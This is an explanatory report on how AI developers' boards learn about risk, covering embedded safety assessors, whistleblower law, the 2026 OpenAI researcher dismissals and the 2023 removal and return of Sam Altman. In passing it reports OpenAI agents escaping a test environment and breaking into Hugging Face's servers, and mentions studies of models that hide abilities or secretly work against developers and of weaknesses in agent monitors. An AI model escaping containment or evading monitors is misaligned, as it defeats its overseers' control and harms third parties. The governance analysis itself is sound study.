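Each of these people made a defensible summary. But the directors never learned that the cause was unknown or that the tester wanted six weeks, which are the two facts most likely to make them consider a delay.

If each of the four summaries had an 80% chance of preserving those facts, they would reach the board only 41% of the time. If the testers reported directly to a board committee, with only one summary, the facts would reach it 80% of the time. With both routes open, the chance would be 88% if the routes failed independently, but a chief executive who influences both can make them fail together.

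### Do outside directors help?

Outside directors, who do not work for the company, are less beholden to its chief executive but usually know less about the business. A simple comparison between companies cannot easily show whether outside directors help, because a company may appoint them in response to trouble.

Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas got around this problem in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010). In the early 2000s, new US rules required listed companies to have audit committees made up entirely of independent directors. Some companies already complied, while others had to add independent directors whether or not they were doing well. They used this difference to estimate how independent directors affected profitability, market value and stock returns. They treated a company as easy to understand if many stock analysts followed it and the analysts' forecasts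 were accurate and close together.

Adding outsiders to the board made little difference on average, because performance improved at companies where information was easy to obtain and worsened where it was hard to obtain.

An AI developer is probably one of the companies that outside directors find hard to learn about, because its most important information is technical and secret, and much of it goes out of date within months. The study measured financial performance, though, so stopping a profitable but dangerous product would have counted as a failure by the outside directors. A charity also needs directors who have no stake in the business. The finding therefore supports making information easier for outside directors to get more than it supports replacing them with insiders.

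### Internal audit, and staff for the board

Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) that developers should manage risk the way banks and other large companies do. In those companies, operating teams manage their own risks, a risk department advises and challenges them, and internal auditors check both and report directly to the board. Schuett thinks auditors could find weak risk management, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger and receive reports from whistleblowers. He presents this as an obvious first step that might not be sufficient.

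The main difficulty is expertise. An auditor can easily check whether a team ran the required tests before a release and whether anyone changed the conclusions afterwards. It is much harder to judge whether the tests could have detected a model that was hiding its abilities, and most people who can judge this work for the laboratories. Auditors who plan their work a year ahead may also miss a risk that appeared last month. Even so, an audit of procedure would have caught the failure in the illustration, because the auditor could have compared the tester's memo with the board paper.

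A board could go further and employ a few analysts and a lawyer who answer only to the directors. They could read test results as they came in and tell directors which records to request. US-listed companies' audit committees have had a similar power since 2002, when Congress let them hire lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense. Executives might object that such a staff would become a second management, and if the friendly-boards model is right, they would also volunteer less information. The staff still seems worth having if it finds much more than the executives stop volunteering.

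Directors would also have to use any powers they had to obtain information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body of outside trustees that elects some of the company's directors, may request an outside review of its risk report. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that the trust had not done so for the August 2026 edition.

### Protected reporting and the dismissals of 2026

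California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives some employees a legal route to the board. Large developers must let staff who work on serious safety risks report catastrophic dangers anonymously. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director whom a report accuses. This limits management's power to filter what the board hears, although a developer can release a model well before the next quarterly update.

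The Act also bars retaliation against these employees for taking such concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. Outside assessors are not on that list, and OpenAI soon dismissed three researchers in a dispute over contact with one.

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees, whom *The Wall Street Journal* identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

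The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally, without details, that it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the company had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property. On 8 October they wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the OpenAI Foundation board committee that reviews safety. They warned that the dismissals could discourage other employees from raising concerns and working with outside safety groups (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

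OpenAI answered the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, but it did not describe what they had shared.

Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whose account is right. An employee can break a confidentiality rule and also be right about a danger. But other staff respond less to the truth of the matter than to what they saw, which was three colleagues losing their jobs after working with outsiders on safety. The board could reduce their fear of doing the same by requiring its own committee to review the dismissal of any employee who works with assessors before the dismissal takes effect.

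### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI's evaluators would have "employee-like access". Such evaluators could help warnings reach the board through fewer people, because they can examine the systems and question the people who build them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that they could check whether a company is keeping its safety commitments.

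Anthropic announced a partnership of this kind with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September. On 15 October it said it had also begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

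OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. The table combines the announced terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes many of them at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | Who receives the findings | What the company may hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | The public, through METR's own reports | Narrowly defined passages. METR may dispute the cuts in public, and Anthropic has no veto. |
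| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | The public, through two reports | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and reward | The public | Confidential information |
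| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | OpenAI and the public | Confidential information, and results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some publication | Confidential information |

Apollo's terms also restrict whom it can talk to and what it can publish from those conversations. It may not publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo may say so. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry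 it won't be enough* (2026). An employee therefore cannot rely on this route to warn someone without OpenAI's knowledge.

Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

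The critics are right that this falls well short of an employee's access. For a board, the bigger gap is probably in what the assessments cover. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is what directors most need to know. A second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, would come closer to checking this, because Transluce would learn how test results influence decisions to release models.

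Limited access can still produce useful findings. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had found several new weaknesses in three weeks of testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The Hugging Face investigators had only six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites this as a reason to doubt such studies, though the magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.

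Redaction causes a different problem, as a separate METR study of Anthropic showed in November. METR spent about eleven weeks examining internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so readers had to trust METR's judgement more than they should, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

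Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That is a reasonable case for withholding the details from the public, but not from the company's own directors, who could ask for the complete version and invoke section 220(d) if management refused.

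The companies also choose who assesses them. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, though developers give it free access to their models. Goodfire's position is more awkward, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Financial auditing rules partly address this conflict of interest by requiring the audit committee of a US-listed company, rather than its management, to hire the outside auditor, set its pay and receive its reports. An AI developer's board could hire its safety assessors on the same terms.

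## What did OpenAI's board know before it dismissed Sam Altman?

OpenAI had no embedded assessors in 2022 and 2023, and directors who did not work there relied on its executives, above all Altman, to tell them what was happening. The board had nine members when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Three ran the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Three others left during 2023. By that autumn the only outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. These three and Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman.

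Most of the evidence about what the board knew comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Lawyers questioned former directors and executives under oath in 2025, and jurors in Oakland heard from several of them in May 2026, mostly on video. Musk's lawyers chose their questions to support his claim that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled the board.

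### The launch of ChatGPT

Toner testified that the board learned about ChatGPT from social media rather than from the company's leaders (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). She saw screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being very well informed (Robertson and Lopatto, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, 2026).

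Two other former directors supported Toner's account under oath. McCauley agreed in her deposition that Altman's failure to tell the board before launching ChatGPT was one of the incidents that led to his dismissal, according to excerpts in Heath's *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (2026). Shivon Zilis, who left the board in 2023, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT's release without any communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so her testimony alone would be weak evidence, but it is consistent with Toner's.

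Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, gave OpenAI's side in *The Economist* in May 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. This might explain why managers did not think the launch was worth the board's time, but it does not contradict Toner's claim that nobody told her about it.

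The outside directors had some knowledge of OpenAI's technology. Toner testified that the board saw a demonstration of GPT-4, a much stronger model, in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Brockman and Sutskever were also directors and presumably knew about the launch, so they too could have told the others. The omission looks worse now than it would have at the time, because few people expected ChatGPT to become so popular. Still, a charity set up to manage AI's effects on the public had good reason to want notice of its first public chatbot.

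### Who owned the OpenAI Startup Fund

OpenAI announced the Startup Fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, with money from Microsoft and other partners. In her sworn deposition, Toner said the outside directors found out by accident that Altman owned it. She said founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund worked and whether its interests conflicted with those of OpenAI's investors. He emailed the board to find out, and the replies showed that Altman owned the fund. Toner knew about the dinner only from D'Angelo.

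OpenAI was giving engineers' time and expertise to the fund's companies, and the directors first worried that the OpenAI investors who had paid for this help might never benefit from it. They then worried about Altman himself, whom the board had counted as an independent director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI. According to Toner, he had not disclosed his stake in the fund.

In early 2024 OpenAI denied that Altman had a financial interest in the fund. It said that he had not invested in it, and that it had put the fund in his name as a temporary arrangement to get started quickly. It then transferred control from Altman to another manager. The directors' suspicion was natural, because the owner of a venture fund's general partner usually collects fees and a share of the profits.

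Even then, the directors needed to know about Altman's ownership to judge his independence. They could have asked earlier. Many boards have each director fill in a yearly questionnaire about outside interests, and an honest answer from Altman would have revealed it. The directors instead found out through a dinner party.

### Statements about safety reviews

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, a staff committee that reviewed models before release. In McCauley's deposition, Musk's lawyer described three incidents involving this committee and asked whether each was a factor in the dismissal. She said yes each time. The word "misrepresentation" in the transcript is the lawyer's, though she accepted it under oath.

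The first incident was Altman's statement that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2025 that Toner asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. This detail has weaker support than McCauley's answer. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California excluded Hagey's article as hearsay, along with the parts of McCauley's deposition that quoted it.

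McCauley also confirmed that Altman had not told the board about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the committee's review. Microsoft, which ran the test, first denied to *The New York Times* in 2024 that it had used GPT-4 there, then acknowledged that some tests had included an early version of the model without prior review. This acknowledgment supports the claim that someone skipped the review, but not that Altman knew about it at the time and chose not to tell the board.

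The last incident concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the dismissal. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had said the model did not need the safety board's review. She checked with Jason Kwon, the department's head, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". A lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered "No", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. She also described the difference more mildly, as a "misalignment" between the two men.

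The evidence for this incident is stronger than for the other two because Murati knew first-hand what Altman told her. But he made the statement to her, not the board. McCauley said the directors saw screenshots of it. They took it as evidence of how Altman treated the safety process when they were not present.

Altman has answered these accounts mostly in general terms. He told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, put it to him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reported.

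David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as an expert on nonprofits for Musk's side, which paid him $1,500 an hour. He told the jury that a board could not accept a false statement that no review was needed, even if the model turned out to be safe (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). He was assuming that Molo's version of events was true. If it was, his point is sound, because the outside directors had no tests of their own to rely on.

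### The attempts to remove directors

In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors published a paper on how governments and companies signal their intentions about AI. They praised Anthropic for holding back the release of its chatbot and were more critical of OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT. In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that Altman reacted to the paper by lying to other directors to push her off the board, according to Fortune (2024). McCauley gave a narrower account under oath, agreeing that Altman had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously leave.

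A person familiar with Altman's view told *The New Yorker* in December 2023 that Altman accepted he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director, but denied trying to manipulate the board. The attempt itself is therefore undisputed, but there is disagreement over what he told each director about the others' opinions.

Altman did have some support from Sutskever, who said in his October 2025 deposition that he had found the paper a strange thing for a director to publish, and "not far from obviously inappropriate". Sutskever had discussed Toner's departure with Altman and at one point had supported it. A chief executive may fairly tell the board that a director's public criticism of the company can make its work harder, but he may not invent a colleague's agreement, as McCauley accused Altman of doing.

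By Toner's account, the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing Altman when the dispute over the paper broke out, so the paper cannot have started the move against him. The dispute seems to have mattered because the directors could check the facts themselves. McCauley needed no technical knowledge or internal records to compare what she had said with what Altman reportedly told others.

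Toner described an earlier attempt to remove D'Angelo. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, because Quora's product Poe offered chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors. The board had already agreed that a director would have to leave only if he was closely involved with a company training its own advanced models, which Quora was not doing. Brockman then argued instead that D'Angelo's double role as customer and director was confusing staff. Toner persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo first, and later learned that Altman had never tried to solve the problem with him. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse, because D'Angelo had begun to supervise the company more actively. They might reply that it is fair to be concerned about a director who sells competitors' products.

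The board was also recruiting new members. The outside directors wanted an AI safety expert and considered four researchers, while Altman generally proposed people from commercial start-ups. Toner testified that Altman was stalling and contributed to a deadlock. If one of the researchers had joined, the board would have had an outside director who could question the safety reports without help. McCauley counted the failure to appoint such a director among the reasons for the dismissal.

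### How the executives' complaints reached the board

Murati had complained to Altman long before the directors acted. In a document dated 30 September 2022, she wrote that "constant panic" over projects and people was causing chaos, and she asked him to raise concerns with her directly so that she would not hear of them from others. She apparently gave the document to Altman, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). That was a reasonable way to handle a disagreement about management, but it left the complaint with the person it was about.

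Sutskever, who was a director throughout, testified in his deposition that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year before it happened. He had thought it was not feasible and was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. That condition was met in 2023, when departures left six directors and the three outsiders could form a majority with him. For about a year, the director best placed to warn the outsiders had not thought it worth trying, so Altman was not the only insider who kept information from them.

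The process that led to the dismissal began when Sutskever approached Toner with his concerns. He then talked with all three outside directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots. Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo and wrote on its first page that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying" and that Altman undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he had written this. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

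Ilya Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, and used disappearing email because he was afraid the memo would leak. He testified that he did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did little to check her information. In one passage, Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He also did not ask Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, and in 2025 he still did not know whether that model had gone through the safety board.

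When lawyers asked Sutskever why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said it "didn't occur" to him. He had fully believed Murati. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to other employees, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he didn't know whether they had. He told the lawyers he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge in such matters, though he did not say that his view of the facts had changed.

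On GPT-4 Turbo, Sutskever's memo passed on screenshots from Murati, so it added much less than a second independent source would have. But the directors also talked to Murati themselves, and Toner testified that those conversations were a significant factor in the decision. They also had their own experience of the Startup Fund and of Altman's attempts to remove their colleagues.

Murati never fully shared the directors' conclusion. She testified that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and that he was at times deceptive. But she also called her concerns "completely management related", said she had wanted him to remain chief executive, and pressed the board to explain the dismissal more fully. Toner said that after the dismissal Murati seemed uninterested in telling her own team about her part in it. The directors had taken evidence from Murati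 about Altman's conduct, but they seem not to have found out in time that she did not support dismissing him.

The three outside directors and Sutskever deliberated without Altman and Brockman. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the directors remove a colleague by written consent, without a meeting or warning. The four signed the consent on 16 November and announced the dismissal the next day. Their secrecy protected employees who feared retaliation and prevented Altman from lobbying the directors one at a time, but it also kept him from pointing out any mistakes in the memo before they acted on it.

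The directors could have formed a special committee with its own lawyers, as *Kalisman* allows, to interview Kwon, Lightcap and others and write down what they said. But a board has to form such a committee openly, so Altman would have known that something was happening, and the directors chose secrecy over a better inquiry.

### The WilmerHale review

When Altman returned, the new board agreed to an investigation. Taylor and Summers led a special committee that hired the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI announced the results on 8 March 2024. According to its summary, the lawyers held dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, advisers to the old board and other witnesses, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

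WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down. It concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had not acted because they thought OpenAI's products were unsafe or insecure, because it was developing them too fast, or because of its finances or anything it had told investors and the companies it did business with. The lawyers criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

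On this last point Sutskever largely agrees. He testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters".

OpenAI has never published a full report, and its summary does not disclose whether the lawyers believed Altman or his accusers about the Startup Fund, the safety reviews or Toner's paper. A chief executive could mislead a board several times without the board being legally required to dismiss him, so the phrase "did not mandate removal" does not clear Altman of any particular accusation. It does not support the accusations either.

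People also disagree about the investigators' independence. McCauley testified that she had doubted that Taylor could make impartial decisions about Altman. Altman had earlier proposed Taylor for the board, and she recalled, with some hesitation, Taylor saying he had known Altman for a very long time. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence but was too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

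The jury in Musk's case never heard the investigation's findings. Before the trial, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that witnesses could mention that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the dismissal, but could not say that a prominent firm had investigated independently and that OpenAI had relied on the result. Judge Gonzalez Rogers reasoned that such testimony would require a "mini-trial" about the investigation. Musk had argued that OpenAI was disclosing privileged material selectively. A company that publishes an investigation's conclusion but withholds the evidence is open to this objection even if the conclusion is right.

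### The exchange in *The Economist*

Toner and McCauley defended the dismissal in *The Economist* on 26 May 2024. They wrote that senior leaders had privately told the board that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying", and had described some of his behaviour as psychological abuse. They complained that OpenAI had given few details of WilmerHale's reasoning and had not shown the report to employees or the public. They concluded from their experience that AI companies cannot reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit, and that governments need to regulate them. McCauley repeated the charge of a "toxic culture of lying" in video testimony that jurors watched two years later (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*).

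Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine a few days later that they did not accept these claims. They wrote that Toner and McCauley had both given ample evidence to WilmerHale, whose review had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. They added that they had found him highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact with the company.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Toner had said in December 2023 that the dismissal was about a lack of trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). She and McCauley complained that they could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety reviews. That complaint did not require them to show that any model was dangerous, and a finding that safety concerns did not cause the dismissal does not rebut it.

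Taylor and Summers' experience is relevant but weak evidence about 2022 and 2023. They dealt with Altman just after he had lost his job over doubts about his candour, while the committee they led was investigating him, and most people would be forthcoming in that position.

### Concealment, weak oversight or lost trust?

The claim that Altman concealed information from the board rests on testimony from four people, including Toner and McCauley, who supervised him, and Murati and Sutskever, who worked with him every day. All four testified under oath that he had lacked candour on more than one occasion. Some of the underlying facts are hardly disputed. OpenAI accepts that the Startup Fund was in Altman's name, and Taylor and Summers did not claim that anyone had told the outside directors about ChatGPT.

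It is harder to show that Altman meant to deceive the board, and he denies that he was dishonest. He may have thought that a research release was not the board's business, or regarded the fund as a formality. The witnesses are also not fully independent of one another, since much of the memo came from Murati, and Toner and McCauley formed their views together and lost their seats when Altman returned. The most serious evidence is Murati's account of GPT-4 Turbo and McCauley's account of the attempt to remove Toner, because each had direct knowledge of part of what happened and an innocent explanation is harder to find.

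The board's own failings partly explain why it didn't know more. Toner was already used to being poorly informed when ChatGPT came out, and almost a year passed before she and her colleagues acted. If they had responded with a written rule on which launches and tests the board had to be told about, they could later have shown that Altman broke it. The directors also seem to have got information when they asked for it. D'Angelo's email revealed who owned the fund, and Toner's request for documents reportedly exposed the missing approvals. When Altman proposed giving several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a former director he hoped would rejoin the board, the outside directors heard about it in advance, objected and stopped it.

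McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. A passive board makes it easier for a chief executive to leave things out, but it doesn't excuse him for doing so. The directors' record-keeping is harder to judge. They had emails about the fund and D'Angelo's supposed conflict, but they asked Sutskever for screenshots, which suggests that they had few records of their own.

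Both sides have described the dismissal as a breakdown of trust. WilmerHale used almost those words, and Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. A breakdown of trust probably best explains why the directors acted when they did, but it doesn't settle who was at fault. Trust can break down because a chief executive misleads his board or because directors believe a colleague's account too readily.

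The evidence shows fairly clearly that the outside directors did not know things they needed to know and usually learned them later from someone other than Altman. It supports their decision to stop relying on him more strongly than it supports any particular accusation of lying. The law did not require them to prove that he had lied before dismissing him. But their public statement said only that he had not been "consistently candid", and employees who had never seen the emails or the memo had little reason to take the directors' word over his.

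## Why could the board not make its decision hold?

The four directors who dismissed Altman had the legal power to do so. Five days later he was chief executive again, and three of the four had lost their seats.

### Five days in November 2023

On Thursday evening, 16 November, the board told Murati that she would become interim chief executive the next day. On Friday she phoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news, according to court documents examined by GeekWire. Scott wrote that she sounded "like she had been run over by a truck". At noon California time, the directors told Altman of their decision and published it.

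OpenAI (2023) explained the dismissal in two sentences. The board had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid" with it, which hindered its work, and it no longer had confidence in him. The directors gave no examples. They expected a "seamless transition" under Murati, with Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman, staying and reporting to her. Brockman resigned within hours, and so did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and several other researchers.

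Over the weekend several investors pressed for Altman's return, and the directors discussed it with him. They also considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever recalled that he was very unhappy about the merger idea but the other directors were "a lot more supportive". He also recalled that Anthropic soon dropped it because of practical obstacles, which he could not name. One may have been Microsoft's right to approve any merger, which it had gained through its 2019 investment.

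Murati wanted to rehire Altman. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, so OpenAI had its third chief executive in three days. Nadella then announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and members of their team. Microsoft soon extended the offer to every OpenAI employee.

On Monday, employees threatened in an open letter to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Eventually 745 of about 770 employees (97%) signed. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed too. The employees complained that the board had replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company", according to The Verge Today (2026).

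The two sides settled late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into the events. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman wrote that the company had not lost "a single employee".

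### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The boss can always overrule the subordinate. But if only the subordinate has found a good project, and their interests are close enough, the boss does best to accept the proposal.

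Suppose she learns enough to choose 30% of the time and he does 80% of the time. She makes the choice herself in 30% of cases. In another 56% (80% of the remaining 70%), she approves whatever he suggests, and in the last 14% neither knows enough to start anything. He controls more decisions than she does, although he has no right to make any of them.

OpenAI's outside directors had been in a similar position for years, because they relied on Altman for information. In November 2023 they overruled him anyway. They then found that the people who have to carry out a decision can leave, a limit that the model does not include. The table shows what each group could withdraw and what it would have lost by doing so.

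| Group | What it could withdraw | What it stood to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Their labour and their knowledge of how to build the models | Little, if Microsoft matched their pay and shares |
| Microsoft | Computing power and further funding | Much of a $13 billion investment and its main source of advanced models, though it would still have a licence to OpenAI's technology |
| Other investors | The money for a planned purchase of employees' shares | The value of the stakes they already held |
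| The outside directors | Altman's job | Their influence over the technology, but no money, since they owned no shares |

The employees had the most power, but only if they acted together. An engineer who resigned alone would have lost her colleagues and her unvested shares, and the company would have carried on. Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk because everyone could move to Microsoft together.

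### Microsoft's leverage

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board. It had the right to approve changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, mergers and dissolution, but not the choice of a chief executive. It also had the supercomputers that OpenAI used. The messages GeekWire describes show Microsoft preparing to hire OpenAI's staff, not threatening to cut off OpenAI's access to the supercomputers.

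By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., ready to file on Monday morning. Nadella put the cost of taking in the staff at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested shares. That averages about $32 million per employee. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that at the trial he acknowledged an offer of up to $29 billion but denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman.

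Nadella's denial may well be true, because he did not need to demand anything. He said in his deposition that hiring the staff was not his preference, but that losing them to competitors would have been worse. At the trial he told jurors, "We wanted to hang on to the band" (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). Once the employees had a credible alternative, the directors had to choose between reinstating Altman and losing almost all the staff.

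Microsoft also influenced who joined the new board. On 21 November Altman exchanged messages about candidates with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* reproduces the messages with the names restored. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. Neither was appointed. Smith thought Summers "too risky", and Altman asked the Microsoft executives whether they could "live with it".

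Musk's lawyers presented these messages as proof of Microsoft's power over the nonprofit. Nadella answered that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. When a lawyer asked what options Microsoft would have had in that case, he said "None", according to The American Bazaar. It also reports that OpenAI initially appointed none of the 13 or 14 people Microsoft had suggested. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined the board the following March.

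Nadella was right about Microsoft's formal authority, and the appointment of Summers suggests that its actual influence was limited too. But Altman probably would not have asked whether Microsoft could accept a board if Microsoft's opinion made no difference. Nadella also told the court that he had not looked for candidates with a safety background, because he did not think safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough to ensure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up". That was a sensible aim for OpenAI's largest investor, but a charity created to make AI safe needed more from its directors.

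### Did the board fail because it prepared badly?

The directors prepared the vote carefully but did not plan for its aftermath. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", which fits WilmerHale's finding that the board did not foresee the turmoil.

The board's worst mistake was probably to rely on Murati without securing her support. Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati had failed to understand her own "pivotal role". Both had a point. Murati had to face hundreds of angry colleagues with almost nothing to tell them. But some of the directors' best evidence had come from her, so the board could not easily justify the dismissal without her.

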